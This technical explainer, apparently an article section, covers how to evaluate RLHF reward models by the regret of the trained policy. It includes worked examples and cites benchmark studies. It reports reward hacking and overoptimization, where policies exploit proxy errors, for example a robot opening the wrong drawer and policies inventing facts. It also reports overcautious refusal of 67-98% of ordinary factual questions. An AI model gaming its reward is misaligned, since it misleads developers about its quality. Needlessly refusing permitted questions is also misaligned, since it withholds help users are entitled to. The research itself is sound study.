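# Measuring reward models by what the optimized policy does rather than by preference accuracy

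## What is a reward model, and what should a score for it predict?

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A higher number means that people would probably like the answer better. To train a language model, developers have it write answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

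Developers need a learned function because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The learned function is an approximation, and training then optimizes the system heavily against it. Developers choosing between two reward models want to know beforehand which one will produce the better system. The usual test measures how often a reward model agrees with people about which answer in a pair is better, using pairs it did not see during fitting. This agreement may not predict much about the resulting system. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites recent work in which it often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after RLHF. The alternative is to judge a reward model by what a system trained on it does, or by a quantity that predicts this and is easier to measure.

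### From pairwise preferences to a number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Then they optimize the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, these steps used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts with compared answers, and another 31,000 prompts to optimize the model.

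People are asked to compare answers, rather than give marks out of ten or write model answers, partly because they often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes this point and gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, and the label records that preference but not its strength.

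To turn wins into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the winner's term, and only the gap between the scores remains:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

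Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the same formula by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus random noise, which varies by occasion, and picks whichever answer looks better. The formula is exact if the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. This derivation treats every disagreement between judges as noise around one shared scale. Real annotators also differ in values and expertise, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the fitted reward.

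Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where x is the prompt, and the fit minimizes the average over the dataset. A pair that the model ranks the right way round by a margin of 2 costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by 2 costs 2.13. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) into one number. Practitioners mostly make a single pass over the data, according to Lambert, to avoid overfitting.

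Because the loss contains only differences between scores, adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the loss. The data therefore do not determine a zero point, and a raw score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Researchers have to put reward models' scores on a common scale before comparing them.

### Optimizing a policy against the reward model

The policy π is the system being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y. The reference policy π₀ is the policy before reward training.

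Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. It draws n answers from a fixed policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The value of n determines how strongly the output is optimized for that score. A larger n makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. It samples answers, scores them, and shifts probability toward those that did better than expected. With R̂ for the fitted reward model, the standard objective is to maximize

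E[R̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on answers that π₀ rarely gives. Without the penalty, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

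For a given prompt this objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(R̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. So each extra β of score multiplies an answer's odds by e, about 2.7. A large β leaves the policy close to where it began. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring answer, however rare that answer was at the start, so long as π₀ gave it some probability.

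A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z(x), so in practice an algorithm approaches the solution by sampling. Three are in common use:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and clips its updates so that the policy cannot move far in one step.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several answers to the same prompt and credits each with its score minus the average score of the others.
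- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also draws a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean score, divides by its standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping without the second network.

The choice of optimizer affects the result. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that plain REINFORCE, the older algorithm on which RLOO builds, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across the tested pairings of dataset and base model. The quality of a trained policy therefore reflects the optimizer as well as the reward model, which makes it harder to infer the reward model's quality from the policy's, or the reverse.

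### True reward, gold reward and regret

The true reward, R, is the score that would express exactly what people want. In most applications nobody has it, so the policy maximizes a proxy reward instead, the fitted reward model R̂. For experiments, researchers replace R with something they can measure, called a gold reward. The term comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxies on its labels. They could then measure the gold score throughout optimization, and found that it rose at first and later fell, a pattern called overoptimization. A checkable criterion, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, can also serve as the gold reward. Results from this method apply to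 people only as far as the gold reward resembles human judgment.

Much of the theory about comparing rewards deals with agents that act over many steps, and it uses the language of Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities for moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A policy's expected reward, J(π), is the average over its possible histories of the discounted sum

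R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Answering a single prompt is the one-step case. The prompt is the starting state and the entire answer is one action, after which the episode ends. Only the first term of the sum survives, there is nothing to discount, and no next state matters. What remains is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π(·|x)

Below, J means expected *true* reward unless stated otherwise. It excludes the KL penalty because the penalty is a training tool, not part of what people want from an answer.

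Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy:

Regret = J(policy optimized for R) − J(policy optimized for R̂)

Researchers evaluate both policies with the true reward, so the proxy affects the result only through the policy it produced. They often divide the result by the difference between the highest and lowest possible J, so that 0 means no loss and 1 means the worst possible outcome.

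Definitions differ in which policy they put on the left. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a policy that is optimal for the true reward. When a KL penalty or a small n limits the optimization, it is fairer to use the policy that the same limited procedure would produce if it optimized R, because otherwise losses caused by the limit are attributed to the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where R is unknown. It considers a set of plausible rewards around the fitted one and, for each, measures the gap to the best policy under that reward.

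### What a score should predict

Liu and colleagues explain why a reward model that is nearly right on average can still lead to bad results. The policy's answers after training are not a random sample from the data used to measure the average error. Optimization selects answers with a high R̂, and an answer can have a high R̂ because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The error that matters is the error on the selected answers, which may have been rare in the preference data or missing from it. In practice, such answers tend to be repetitive, verbose or stylistically overdone.

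So a useful score for a reward model should predict the regret of the policy trained on it, or at least how several reward models would rank by that regret. Both depend on the reference policy, the optimizer, and how far β or n lets the optimization go, as well as the reward model. A score that ignores all of these other factors can at best be right on average over the ways people might use the reward model. Existing scores fall into three families.

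Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the human or gold label. It is easy to compute and needs only labelled pairs. However, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an accuracy figure holds only for the data it was measured on, while optimization necessarily shifts the distribution of answers. Benchmarks add to this mismatch. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that RLHF applies the reward model only to on-policy answers, which are sampled from the policy during training, whereas benchmark pairs are off-policy, meaning they come from other sources.

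Distances between reward functions, such as EPIC (from Gleave and colleagues) and STARC (from Skalse and colleagues), compare R̂ with R directly, without a training run. But they require R, the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. When it is unavailable, they suggest clustering reward models from different methods or data, and argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. However, reward models that share a flaw, such as being fitted to the same annotators' habits, could agree closely and all be wrong.

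The remaining family of methods trains a policy on the proxy and measures the policy's regret. This takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could be due to either the reward model or the optimizer. A good result can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct, but if the agent is deployed where A is out of reach, it goes to C instead of B.

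Still, of the three measures, only regret measures the outcome itself, and it does so for one policy and one optimizer. Accuracy and distance are useful only to the extent that they predict regret.

### A case with ten answers

A toy case lets us compute every score on the same reward model. There is one prompt with ten possible answers, numbered 0 to 9 from worst to best, and their true rewards rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. The proxy reward matches the true reward for answers 1 to 9 but gives answer 0 a score of 2. The reference policy produces answer 0 with probability 0.001 and each of the others with probability 0.111.

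| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Proxy reward | 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Reference probability | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

This is an MDP with one state, ten actions and one step. The highest and lowest true rewards differ by exactly 1, so regret here is already a fraction of the attainable range.

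## How do you test a reward model by training a policy on it?

To measure regret, researchers train one policy on the reward model and another on a gold reward, which stands in for the true reward. They then compare the two policies' scores on the gold reward.

### Setting up the test

The experimenter begins by choosing the gold reward. One option is a reward model much larger than the ones under test. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models from different model families to judge proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The two gold models' scores had a correlation of 0.925, and judges from an unrelated family agreed with the average on about 86% of 444 test pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) fitted ten reward models to copies of one dataset, with a different share of the labels flipped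 in each copy, and used each model in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Ten trained policies were enough to compare 90 pairs of proxy and gold. In robotics, the gold reward can come from a simulator that reports directly whether the robot did the task.

The next step is to train two policies, one on the reward model being tested and one on the gold reward. Both start from the same reference policy and use the same prompts, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, so only the reward differs. The run on the gold reward is a control. If that policy also turns out badly, the optimizer or the training budget is at fault, and the reward model may be fine.

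Runs with the same settings can still optimize the policy by different amounts. In the exact solution π₀ · e^(R̂/β), only the ratio R̂/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A reward model with widely spread scores will therefore push a policy further than one with tightly bunched scores, even if both rank answers identically. To separate the reward model's errors from the scale of its scores, the experimenter measures the gold reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy at regular intervals, then compares runs at equal KL. Wang and colleagues had the policy answer 500 prompts every 10 steps and interpolated between measurements.

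Experimenters do not need to measure the KL for best-of-n, because it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) at n = 256. They can also draw the largest batch once and use it to compute the expected result for every smaller n.

Training involves chance, so the whole comparison has to be repeated with different random seeds. Three runs per reward model are common, but with so few, an exact two-sided permutation test can never give a p-value below 0.1, because six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. With five runs per reward model, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008.

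### Turning two policies into one number

Wen and colleagues define regret for a policy π that has moved a KL distance λ from the reference policy:

Regret = [max J(π′) − J(π)] / [max J(π′) − min J(π′)]

The maximum and minimum run over all policies π′ with KL(π′ ‖ π₀) < λ, and J is expected gold reward. But nobody can compute this for a language model, because the best policy is unknown and it is hard to make training reach a chosen KL.

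Wen and colleagues therefore use a stand-in, the normalized drop ratio:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here π is the policy trained on the proxy and π* is the policy trained on the gold reward with the same hyperparameters. The ratio is the share of the possible improvement that training on the proxy achieved. A value of 1 means no loss, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means that the policy ended up worse than it started. Wen and colleagues label this ratio "regret" in their graphs, even though a higher value means less loss. A positive relationship between accuracy and "regret" in those graphs therefore means that more accurate reward models trained better policies.

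The ratio has no lower limit, and it becomes unstable when training on the gold reward brings little gain. It also compares policies trained with the same settings rather than policies with the same KL.

Wang and colleagues use a measure that takes less compute because it doesn't require training a policy on the gold reward. They put both rewards on a common scale, then compute 1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in proxy reward), which is the share of the proxy reward gain that is not matched by a gain in gold reward. This measures how much the proxy score is inflated, but not how much better a policy trained on the gold reward would have been.

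### The ten answers after training

The ten-answer example is small enough to calculate all of this exactly. In it, the proxy overrates only answer 0, the worst answer. The reference policy's mean true reward is 0.555. The table shows the results when training reaches the exact optimum.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward, trained on proxy | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| Mean true reward, trained on true reward | 0.71 | 0.946 |
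| Normalized drop ratio | 0.93 | −1.4 |
| KL from reference, trained on proxy | 0.17 | 6.8 |
| KL from reference, trained on true reward | 0.15 | 1.3 |

At β = 0.5, training on the proxy multiplies the weight of answer 0 by e⁴, about 55, and the weight of answer 9 by e², about 7. Answer 0 was so rare that its probability is still only 1.5% after training, and the policy keeps 93% of the possible improvement. At β = 0.1, the multipliers are e²⁰, about 485 million, and e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability of answer 0 rises to 99.3%. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.21, so a developer who tested this reward model at 0.5 and then deployed it at 0.1 would have had no warning.

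The last two rows show why KL matters. At β = 0.5 the policies trained on the proxy and on the true reward have moved about equally far, but at β = 0.1 the proxy-trained policy has moved five times as far. A policy trained on the true reward can never get beyond a KL of 2.2, where all its probability is on answer 9. The KL-constrained regret still works here because it compares against the best policy *within* the distance. It is about 0.07 at β = 0.5 and above 0.99 at β = 0.1.

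Best-of-n exposes the same flaw more gradually as n grows. It returns answer 0 whenever answer 0 is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning answer 0 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% | 63% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.557 | 0.856 | 0.997 | 1.062 | 1.226 | 1.632 |
| Mean true reward | 0.555 | 0.848 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.368 |

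The proxy reward keeps rising as n increases. The true reward peaks at 0.970 when n = 23, then declines, and at n = 1000 it is below its starting value.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape in 2022, with proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons labelled by their gold model. They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted:

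Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimizer. (They were originally named α and β, but β already stands for the KL penalty here.) The constant a sets how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The point to stop optimizing is the peak, where the derivative is zero. This is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain falls back to zero at d = a/b.

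Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Under reinforcement learning, a could stay the same for every size while b shrank as the reward model grew, so larger reward models mostly delayed the decline in gold reward. The size of the policy made little difference to the KL at which the gold reward peaked, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

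Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, but the expected gold reward still rises, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues suspect instead that the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They classed an answer as unsupported if it contained any token that their model of the reward model's training data would never produce at that point. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, and the policy wrote more unsupported answers as training went on.

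Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

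Gao and colleagues could not cleanly describe the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. If so, raising the KL budget far above log M adds no gain and risks overoptimization. They fitted proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the peak gold reward under best-of-n. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results support the logarithmic dependence on M more strongly than the square root around it. They tested best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training to future work.

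The gold reward does not always fall. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it levelled off while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, but the gold reward never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in nearly all their runs. When Gao and colleagues did vary the penalty, it acted like early stopping. The gold reward settled sooner, but it was still the same at any given KL distance.

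Because of these curves, a single measurement at the end of training can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language models acting as judges, then used a larger gold judge to give the policies Elo ratings, as in chess. They had trained one judge to reason before giving its verdict, and the policy trained on that judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained on the untrained version of the same judge had a lower peak but was at 542 at that step. Which judge is better therefore depends on whether the developer can stop training at the peak, and finding the peak requires the gold judge.

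### Two optimizers, two verdicts

Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the reference policy, while training can produce answers that the reference policy would almost never give. A reward model can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, for example, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied pairs on which annotators disagree. They fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the share of votes for each answer and another to the majority verdict alone. A third, Gaussian model gave each answer a mean score and a variance, to represent disagreement separately from quality. Votes on pairs cannot determine both quantities, however, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So they also built versions of the Gaussian model with two "anchors", extra labels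 that record whether an answer meets a low and a high quality threshold.

The proxies had 3 billion parameters, the policy had 1 billion, and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, served as the gold standard. Fang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 20,000 samples and scored its answers to 500 held-out prompts. Under best-of-n, which takes less compute than PPO, the three models without anchors did about equally well, so that test alone would not have distinguished them. Under PPO, the policies trained on the majority-vote model and the plain Gaussian model soon lost gold reward, while those trained on the anchored models remained stable.

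The experiment gives weaker evidence about why the anchored models did better. Their extra labels came from a strong external reward model or from language-model judges, so they were trained on information that the other proxies lacked. That information, rather than modelling the variance, may explain part of the benefit. This problem does not affect the divergence among the three models without anchors.

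Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward. Comparing two reward models at equal KL is sound under the same optimizer, but a finding at 4 nats of best-of-n does not carry over to 4 nats of PPO.

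### What one gold number can hide

Even an entirely correct gold reward can be falsely reassuring if it measures only one thing. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The proxy was Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images the probability that the robot has completed the instructed task. The control used the simulator's record of how much of the task was complete. Luo and colleagues did five training runs with each reward and also counted wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

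| Change in percentage points | Trained on Robometer | Trained on task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Wrong-object failures | +10.9 | +1.6 |

The policy trained on Robometer learned to open the wrong drawer in all five runs. Wrong-object failures differed by 9.2 ± 3.8 points between the two rewards (p = 0.008). Success alone would not have revealed this problem, since it gives Robometer a normalized drop ratio of 10.2/13.9, or 0.73, which looks decent for a proxy. KL would not have revealed it either, because these policies ended about as far from the starting policy as policies trained on rewards without this side effect.

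The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm, in 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on task completion. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube when a decoy of nearly the same colour was also present. In one arrangement of the cubes, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%, but in two other arrangements it eliminated the mistake.

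The exact solution for KL-regularized training explains how successes and wrong-object failures can both become more common. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average proxy score is above the policy's overall average. Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures, and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts accomplished little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-object failures. These low-scoring attempts also made Robometer look accurate. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Because all of these averages come from the untrained policy, Luo and colleagues could also use them to forecast the problem before training.

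A flat gold curve can likewise fail to show harm in language models. Wang and colleagues trained policies on two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that were both 79.8% accurate. They then asked the policies 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, and 300 ordinary factual questions. The policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details about the nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of cases. The policies trained on the Llama proxy did so in 17% to 30% of cases, but left 67% to 98% of the factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead.

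Before reward training, the policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so the Qwen proxy made an existing fault somewhat worse. The refusal to answer was largely new, up from 10% and 21%. The average gold reward did not reveal either fault, and finding them required separate tests for specific faults. Such tests are a limited safeguard because a developer has to think of a fault before testing for it.

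### Costs, and errors in the gold reward

Wang and colleagues trained four combinations of policy and proxy with three seeds each, for a total of twelve runs. Each run used 600 steps of 64 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, or 307,200 answers. Luo and colleagues needed 5,040 robot attempts per run, while their forecast needed only 120 to 512. Best-of-n takes less compute when comparing many reward models, because they can all score the same stored answers.

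The control run on the gold reward helps to tell a bad reward model from a bad optimizer, but the result still depends on the training settings. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, the gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a KL penalty of 0.001, but at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. Test reports should therefore state the optimizer and the penalty, and developers who plan to train harder than the test did should not rely on its result.

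Errors in the gold reward are harder to deal with because the test cannot detect them, and it counts any error that the proxy shares as quality. Suppose that the gold reward in the case with ten answers also gave answer 0 a score of 2. The proxy and gold rewards would then be identical, and the normalized drop ratio would be exactly 1 at every β, even though the policy trained at β = 0.1 would still give the worst answer 99% of the time.

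Proxies and gold models are likely to share errors in practice, since proxies are usually trained on the gold model's labels. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the proxies and the gold model were also built on the same family of models. Their gold judge was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. People wrote those stories, so the figure may not hold for stories by a policy optimized to score well with a related judge. When they repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, the result was inconclusive. Using gold models from several families, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the risk but cannot remove errors that all the families share. Gao and colleagues note that their method also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, for instance when an answer only appears to do what they asked.

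Whether overoptimization appears can depend on the choice of gold reward. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model fitted to unflipped labels as gold, the gold reward hardly fell under best-of-n for any proxy. It fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including ones of similar accuracy, when they instead used a gold model fitted with 15% of the labels flipped.

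## What does preference accuracy measure, and what can it miss?

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually start with preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

Razin and colleagues define accuracy for a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of answers:

Accuracy = P[ sign(R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, y′)) = sign(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)) ], with {y, y′} drawn from D

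The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so a tie in the reward model's scores counts as correct only when the two answers are equally good. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the average over those prompts. Accuracy is defined for a given distribution D, so a reward model has no single accuracy that holds for all pairs.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores. Doubling every score, or squeezing them all into a tiny range, can change the trained policy but does not affect accuracy.

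### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

In the case with ten answers, the proxy scores answers 1 to 9 correctly but gives answer 0, the worst, a score of 2. Of the 45 possible pairs, it misranks the 9 that contain answer 0 and ranks the other 36 correctly, so it is 80% accurate. But a policy that maximizes the proxy without any penalty always gives answer 0, for a regret of 1.

The 80% accuracy does not depend on how much the proxy overrates answer 0, so it would be the same with a score of 1.01 or 100. With a score of 1.01, answer 0 becomes more likely than answer 9 only when β falls below about 0.002, so the error is close to harmless. With a score of 100, this happens at a β of about 21, which would ruin almost any training run.

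Accuracy also doesn't depend on where in the ranking the mistakes are. Another proxy might reverse the order of answers 0 to 3 and, separately, the order of answers 4 to 6, but rank everything else correctly. It also gets nine pairs wrong, so it is 80% accurate. But a fully optimized policy would never give any of the misranked answers. It would give answer 9, so the regret is zero.

An even less accurate proxy can have zero regret. Suppose a "reversed proxy" gives answer 9 a score of 1 but ranks the other nine in reverse, from 8/9 for answer 0 down to 0 for answer 8. It is right only about the 9 pairs that contain answer 9, so it is 20% accurate. Razin and colleagues use a reward model of this kind in a proof, and note that its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers. With a million possible answers, that is at most 0.0002%.

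The figures so far count all 45 pairs equally. A developer might instead sample pairs from the reference policy, which produces answer 0 one time in a thousand. If the developer draws two answers independently and keeps the pair when they differ, answer 0 appears in 0.22% of pairs, and the original proxy is 99.8% accurate. The developer would have to check about 445 such pairs, on average, to see one mistake.

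| | Original proxy | Reversed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 45 pairs | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy on distinct pairs from the reference policy | 99.8% | 22.2% |
| Mean true reward at β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.545 |
| Mean true reward at β = 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.88 |
| True reward after full optimization | 0 | 1 |

The more accurate proxy gives the better policy at β = 0.5, where the reversed proxy leaves the policy slightly below the reference policy's 0.555. At β = 0.1, the more accurate proxy gives a far worse policy than the reversed one. Weak optimization (β = 0.5) changes the probabilities of all the answers a little, so the whole ranking matters. Under strong optimization (β = 0.1), the result depends almost entirely on which answer the proxy ranks highest.

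### How the main benchmarks choose their pairs

People also disagree, which adds noise to test sets built from human preferences. If people chose among the ten answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with the true rewards as scores, they would prefer answer 9 to answer 0 only 73% of the time and would be nearly indifferent between neighboring answers. Over all 45 pairs, the true reward would match 60% of their choices and the original proxy would match 55%, so the noise would shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 5.

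*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets at 60% to 70% for this reason. Its own benchmark consists mainly of pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The four main sections hold 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%.

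A pair's difficulty depends on where the rejected answer came from. Some pairs in the Chat section compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. In many Chat Hard pairs, the rejected answer looks good but responds to a slightly different prompt. Code pairs compare correct programs with buggy ones, and safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers a refusal over a dangerous answer and whether it avoids rewarding needless refusals. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, got 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard.

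If each test pair matches a strong model's answer with a weak model's, a reward model can pick the better answer by recognizing the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore took both answers from GPT-4o in most pairs. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into a correct answer. For maths and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution. One pair differs in a single word: the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, the wrong one as an illustration of quantum entanglement. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which preference accuracy counts as fully correct, but it scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

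To measure this effect, they produced every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Each prompt yields nine comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. In three of them the styles match, in three the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in three ("hard accuracy") the wrong answer does. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below chance. A developer can tell more about training from this split than from the average, because a policy can learn to add length and formatting to any answer, right or wrong.

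*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score a reward model can get by guessing. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one above all three, so random guessing gets 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and covers factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The best one averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

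The sixth domain, Ties, contains 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and part on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" loses credit, which is appropriate because a policy trained on it would learn to say "red" every time. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this measure uses the distances between scores.

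The four-answer format also helps in the ten-answer case. If answer 9 is the right one and the three wrong answers are chosen at random from the other nine, the reversed proxy passes 100% of the time and the original proxy only 67%. That is the correct order for a developer who plans to optimize hard. But if the three wrong answers come from the reference policy, the original proxy passes 99.7% of the time, because answer 0 almost never turns up and the test rarely catches the proxy's error on it.

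### Why a small average error guarantees little

Measuring the size of the errors would not solve this problem either. Let ε be the mean squared error of the proxy on the reference policy's answers:

ε = E_π₀[(R̂ − R)²]

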